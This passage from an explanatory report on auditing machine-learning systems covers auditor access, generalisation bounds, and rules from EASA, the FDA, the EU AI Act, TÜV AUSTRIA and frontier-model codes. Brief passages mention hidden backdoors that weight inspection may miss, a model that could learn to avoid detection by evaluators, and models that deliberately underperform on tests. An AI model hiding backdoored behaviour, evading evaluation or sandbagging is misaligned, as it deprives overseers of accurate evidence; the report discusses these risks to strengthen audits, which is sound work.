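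That second result covers training methods much simpler than those used for modern language models, so it doesn't show that inspecting such a model's weights is useless. Neither result shows that any model on sale has a backdoor. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work on this by Goldwasser and other researchers, *Oblivious defense in ML models* (2025).

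### How much access an auditor needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than a system's outputs. With the weights, they can search for failures more effectively, study the network's internal signals and test how further training changes it. They can use training records, code and the developer's own test results to decide where to look. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to interview staff and see records of how the company uses its computers, with more access when the audit is meant to provide more confidence.

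OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of the usual restrictions, along with the model's unedited written reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved less, METR would have to ask whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR concludes that a traditional pre-release test cannot answer this without deep access to internal systems.

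Developers have serious reasons to resist giving auditors access to model weights and training records. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. Training records may contain personal data and commercial secrets, and preparing access takes engineers' time and may delay a release.

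Most of these concerns are about how to arrange access, and auditors can address many of them without taking copies away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team examine sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Cryptographic proofs may eventually replace some inspection of training records. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs about training for models with up to 13 billion weights, taking 16 to 131 seconds per 512-token challenge. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so an auditor could check only a small sample this way.

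The terms of an auditor's access matter as much as its depth. OpenAI had to approve METR's post and, according to METR, could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An auditor who signs such an agreement should secure the right to publish at least the verdict and to say that the developer withheld something.

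How much access is worth demanding depends on the claim:

| Claim | Are outputs enough? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% errors on a defined population | Yes, if the auditor draws the cases and the model doesn't treat them differently | A hash or proof that identifies the deployed version |
| The new version decides almost as the old one did | Yes, on replayed cases | Both hashes |
| The system can fail in a particular way | Yes, one confirmed example is enough | The weights, for a faster search |
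| The model had not seen the test questions | Only if the auditor wrote new ones after training | Training data |
| The model behaves the same when it detects no test | Only in part | Internal signals and records from use |
| Nobody can trigger hidden behaviour | No | Weights and training records, though even these may not be enough |

For the scratch detector, the developer can install version 4.1 on a computer the auditor controls, without explaining how it works. A test on 1,000 random parts and a matching hash on machine A then support the 2% claim. Demanding the full training history would add cost and risk for the developer without tightening the 2% limit.

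## What regulators and certifiers ask for today

The 2% limit for the scratch detector suits one machine and one kind of mistake. Regulators write rules for thousands of products, and none of the rules below sets a maximum error rate for every network. Developers must set that limit, usually from a safety analysis of the product. The rules differ in what evidence they require, how separate the test data must be, and what the developer must do after release.

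### Aviation: a bound and a test of the bound

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is unusual in asking for generalisation bounds by name. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, lists objectives for companies that want approval for a system containing a network. Under Objective LM-04, a company "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14 it should verify them with test data. The paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA can refer to it when setting conditions for a particular project.

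EASA prescribes neither the size of the gap nor the confidence level. The final test result goes to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, so the acceptable error rate depends on what happens when the network is wrong.

EASA acknowledges that the VC bounds it describes are often too large to be useful, and hopes for tighter ones, perhaps through compression. In the meantime, companies can use bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity. An ordinary held-out test can therefore meet a requirement that seems to call for learning theory. EASA notes one drawback, which is that the company needs a large test set as well as its training data. The size needed depends on how strict the claim is.

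The check in LM-14 is weaker than it sounds, because a vacuous bound always passes it. Suppose a company claims a gap of at most 90 percentage points for a network with no training errors, and the network then makes 12 mistakes in 1,000 test cases. The result is consistent with the claim, but the claim is too loose to be useful. The same test gives an exact upper limit of 1.9% on the true error, so an auditor learns far more from the test than from the bound.

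#### What counts as independent test data

For safety-related applications, EASA wants the company to allocate the test set independently of the training and validation sets (DM-07-5), by which it means that the test set shares no data points with them. The test data should ideally come from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at the edge of what an aircraft can do. More critical applications should meet stricter independence requirements.

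For video, it is not enough that the training and test sets share no data points. If a company films 200 landings of 3,000 frames each and splits the frames at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training frames. The company should reserve whole landings for testing instead. If it reserves 40 and the network has no failures on them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of landings with a failure is about 7%. This limit depends on the number of landings, so the 120,000 frames they contain do not lower it.

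EASA's paper also requires the company to show that the data are representative by verifying that they were sampled independently and "according to the right distribution". An auditor should apply this requirement together with DM-07-5. EASA warns that changing the data or training settings after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, in which case the company needs a new one.

Completeness is harder to show. EASA suggests, as one method, dividing every operating parameter, such as altitude or time of day, into ranges and counting the data points in each combination of ranges. With ten parameters and five ranges each, there are about 9.8 million combinations, so even a million data points would leave roughly 90% of them empty. Many of those combinations may never occur in flight, and somebody has to decide which ones matter.

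### What EASA's research projects found

EASA took its interest in theoretical bounds, and its doubts about them, from a 2020 study with the Swiss company Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). The follow-up, *CoDANN II*, covers other parts of the safety case, including how to detect unfamiliar inputs while a system is running.

EASA then commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to carry out a two-year project called MLEAP. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) describe experiments on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and advising drones on how to avoid collisions. They computed several generalisation bounds, first on small models and datasets and then on the aviation tasks.

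The bounds on the gap were precise enough for networks of moderate size to give some confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds also differed in how they behaved across architectures, so the researchers advise against generalising from any one of them.

The project did not find a simple measure of data quality either. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and all needed careful expert interpretation. Results on speech data were not helpful. A company can still use the methods to look for gaps in its data, but a good score does not establish that the data match the target population.

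The researchers also question what a target such as 95% accuracy means, since the remaining 5% of errors may be spread evenly or concentrated in one kind of case. If lightning caused 4% of the damage on aircraft, a network that missed all of it could still find 96% of all damage. They recommend supplementing bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulation of different scenarios and detailed error analysis.

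### When every input can be tested

Developers can avoid the problem of generalisation almost entirely for one kind of aviation system, the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. These systems look up their advice in tables covering positions, speeds and headings. The original tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory, so engineers have trained small networks to reproduce the tables.

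Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, make such a network reproduce its table exactly:

1. They train a network on the table.
2. They run it on every entry and record each one that it gets wrong.
3. They store the correct advice for those entries in a small extra table.
4. In use, the system looks in the extra table first and asks the network only if it finds nothing there.

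The tests used simplified, open-source versions of the system. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each reproduced at least 97% of the original table's entries. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. It gave the same advice as the original for every entry.

The error on the table entries is known to be zero, so the developer needs neither a bound nor a random sample. EASA already makes an exception for networks that imitate a detailed model in this way, and allows a test set generated entirely by that model. However, the exhaustive check covers only the points in the table, not the values between them. The full systems have tables up to 10,000 times larger, and the advice in the original table could itself be wrong.

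Issue 02 does not require perfect agreement for networks in general. Christensen and colleagues present it as an EASA requirement in their abstract, but they write elsewhere in the paper that the method exceeds EASA's requirements. Makers of image networks have to rely on samples in any case, because nobody can list every photograph that a camera might take.

### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the first proposal would limit how critical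 a function AI may perform and would bar safety-related systems from continuing to learn in use, which Issue 02 already excludes.

EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August 2026. The draft extends the paper to systems that operate with little or no human supervision and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

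LM-04 seems to have survived in a new form. Christensen and colleagues match their method to two objectives that split LM-04 into S-LM-06, for a bound stated in advance, and SU-LM-14, for one established afterwards. These numbers do not appear in Issue 02, so they probably come from Proposed Issue 03. If so, EASA has kept the requirement for bounds but created separate objectives for those from theory and those from testing. A company could then no longer substitute a test result for the advance bound unless EASA explicitly allowed it.

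The final version of NPA 2025-07 will settle whether companies must provide a bound at all. EASA's direction is at least clear from the questions it suggested to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). They include how the developer verified that the model generalises and how it detects drift and declining performance after deployment. A company with a project under way should ask EASA which text applies to it.

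*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but gives no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is preparing an industry standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that should fill part of this gap. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

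### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on test data and does not ask for theoretical bounds. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the developer shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The acceptable level of performance therefore depends largely on the older device and the intended use.

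In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles called *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. One is that training and test data should be independent, and that developers should consider every source of dependence, including patients, sites and how the data were acquired. This is better than only forbidding the two sets to share data points, because it also covers different X-rays of the same patient and images from the same scanner. Another principle is that clinical data should represent the intended patients.

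The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that developers applying for approval describe where their test data came from and how they kept them separate from the training data. It also recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant subgroups such as age groups or types of equipment. It also covers monitoring after release. These are recommendations, so a developer may propose another way of showing that the device is safe and effective.

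#### What cleared devices reported

Public records show much less testing than these documents call for. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2020:

- For 126 of them, all the reported studies used data collected in the past and none followed patients forward in time.
- For 93, the summary did not report a test at more than one site.
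- Only 17 reported considering performance in demographic subgroups.
- Of the 71 that gave a sample size, half used 300 cases or fewer.

A test on 300 cases can leave a lot of uncertainty. If 30 of the patients have the disease and the device detects 27 of them, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the exact 95% lower limit is only 76%. Eight of the devices were tested at two sites. Even if a developer chose two sites at random and the device passed at both, this would show only that it would pass at 22% or more of eligible sites.

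*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices. Summaries for 505 of them reported a clinical performance study, while those for 218 stated that there had been none. Of the 505 summaries, 145 gave results by sex and 117 by age group.

Neither study shows how many devices work badly at new sites. The public summaries leave out some of what developers submit, so the FDA may have seen tests that outsiders cannot see. Some devices do simple tasks, such as measuring an organ, for which a technical test may be enough. But a hospital that has only the summary often cannot tell whether anyone tested the device on patients like its own.

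#### Planned changes

A full application for every retrained version would be slow, so American law allows a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and the risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release updates that follow it without applying again.

The quality of such a plan depends on the test it prescribes. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting an inadequate version, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten inadequate updates passes. A careful plan would therefore fix the pass mark and the number of attempts in advance and provide new test cases for each update.

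### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many industries, but most of its performance requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include certain systems used in hiring, credit and education, and safety components of some regulated products. The scratch detector probably falls outside this group, in which case the Act sets no accuracy requirement for it.

Article 10 requires the training, validation and test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical and other settings in which people will use the system. A developer with data only from Austria therefore needs a reason to believe that those data are adequate for a system used in Spain.

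Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The developer must state the system's accuracy, and the measure used, in the instructions. Article 9 comes closest to describing a statistical test. It requires developers to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, which prevents them from choosing the pass mark after seeing the result.

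But the Act sets no value for any of these thresholds. It doesn't specify a confidence level, a minimum number of test cases or a largest acceptable gap between two groups of people, and it doesn't require a generalisation bound. Leaving out a fixed number was reasonable, because one number would make little sense for both a hiring tool and a medical scanner. However, two developers could set very different limits for similar systems and both describe them as appropriate.

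The Act defines test data as data for an independent evaluation, but the definition does not require an outsider to select the test cases. For most of the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, developers may carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Where an outside body does the assessment under the Act's own procedure, it can examine the data sets, ask for more evidence and run its own tests if the developer's are not convincing.

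After release, developers must collect and analyse performance data and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, much as under the American change plans.

#### Later dates and missing standards

Detailed methods are supposed to come from harmonised standards. If a developer follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements that standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing such standards for risk management, data quality, accuracy and other topics, but they missed their original 2025 deadline.

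The delay was one reason the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) to simplify and postpone parts of the Act. The final version entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A standard could require developers to report a confidence interval and justify their sample size, which would make results easier to compare. It is less likely to set one error limit for all systems. Even with a complete set of standards, somebody will have to decide how many errors are acceptable in each use.

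### How a certifier supplies the missing numbers

TÜV AUSTRIA tries to turn the Act's general terms into tests through a voluntary certificate. Its audit catalogue covers software security, performance, ethics and data protection. Schweighofer and colleagues assess performance by combining the sampling procedure in their domain definition, a minimum requirement from a risk analysis, and a statistical test on independent cases. For the scratch detector, this could look as follows.

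| Requirement in the AI Act | Testable version | Scratch detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently representative data | A sampling procedure that a third party can repeat | A random draw from all parts that machine A produces |
| Appropriate level of accuracy | A minimum requirement based on risk | At most 2% of verdicts wrong |
| Thresholds defined before testing | A pass mark for a fixed sample and confidence level | At most 12 mistakes in 1,000 parts, at 95% confidence |
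| Consistent performance over time | Checks for drift and new evidence after changes | A labelled random sample every day, and a new comparison or test for version 4.2 |

This is much closer to a checkable claim than the law's wording is. A competitor can dispute the 2%, and another laboratory can repeat the test. The certificate applies only to the population in the domain definition, and developers will be tempted to define it narrowly. For instance, leaving out oily parts makes the test easier to pass, but the factory will still have them. An auditor should therefore compare the definition with production records before drawing the sample.

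The certificate also has limited legal effect, because the presumption of conformity comes from harmonised standards and not from a private catalogue. An authority may still find the test results persuasive. TÜV AUSTRIA earns money from certification, which is another reason for it to publish the sampling procedure and the pass mark along with the verdict.

### Rules for frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties, which concern severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. These duties barely cover how often a model gives a wrong answer. The developer of the hospital's dosage assistant could meet all of them without measuring the assistant's error rate on dosage questions.

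Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how they can do this. Companies that sign the voluntary code agree to evaluate their models rigorously, make a serious effort to bring out what the models can do, and watch for models that deliberately perform badly. They also commit to outside evaluations, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available.

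The code's closest provision to generalisation is that evaluations should have external validity, meaning that their results should be informative about the model outside the test. The code does not specify a sample size, confidence level or sampling procedure. A fixed sampling rule would be of limited use for assessing weapons risks, because people who want help with a weapon will not send a random sample of requests. For these risks, an auditor needs to know how hard the testers tried, what tools they had and how their effort compares with an attacker's.

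California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents. As signed, the law did not require them to hire an independent auditor, and it set no statistical standard for the tests they describe. The disclosures can show that a developer never tested for some risk or broke its own published rules, but readers still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

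Brundage and colleagues would go further. They propose four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measure how much an outsider can trust an audit's conclusion. At the lowest level, auditors would examine particular systems within a limited period. At the highest, they would continuously verify the developer's claims in ways that could withstand deliberate deception.

Assurance levels do not set an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of test cases. An auditor with excellent access could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer ran a 50-question test honestly, but the test would still be too small to show that the error rate is below a strict limit. A claim about performance therefore needs both a high assurance level and a good statistical test.

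The table compares the main requirements.

| Body or text | Legal force | Evidence asked for | Independence of test data | Theoretical bounds | Duty after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Guidance that EASA can apply to a project | Generalisation bounds, test results, checks of stability and robustness | No data points in common with training data, stricter for critical uses | Requested, but bounds from testing are accepted | Monitoring, and a new check when the model changes |
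| FDA | Approval is binding, guidance is not | Test results for the intended patients, with subgroups and uncertainty | Independent by patient, site and data acquisition | Not requested | Incident reports, and updates under an authorised plan or a new application where needed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Representative data, tests against thresholds set in advance | Data for independent evaluation, though the developer may choose them | Not requested | Monitoring, incident reports, new assessment after substantial changes |
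| TÜV AUSTRIA | Voluntary certificate | Statistical test of a minimum requirement | Independently drawn random cases | Not requested | Checks for drift |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties | Rigorous evaluations of severe risks, usually with outside evaluators | No sampling rule | Not requested | Monitoring and incident reports |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Published risk framework and summaries of assessments | No rule | Not requested | Incident reports and updated disclosures |
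| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Verification of the developer's claims, with more access at higher levels | No statistical rule | Not requested | Continuous verification at the highest level |
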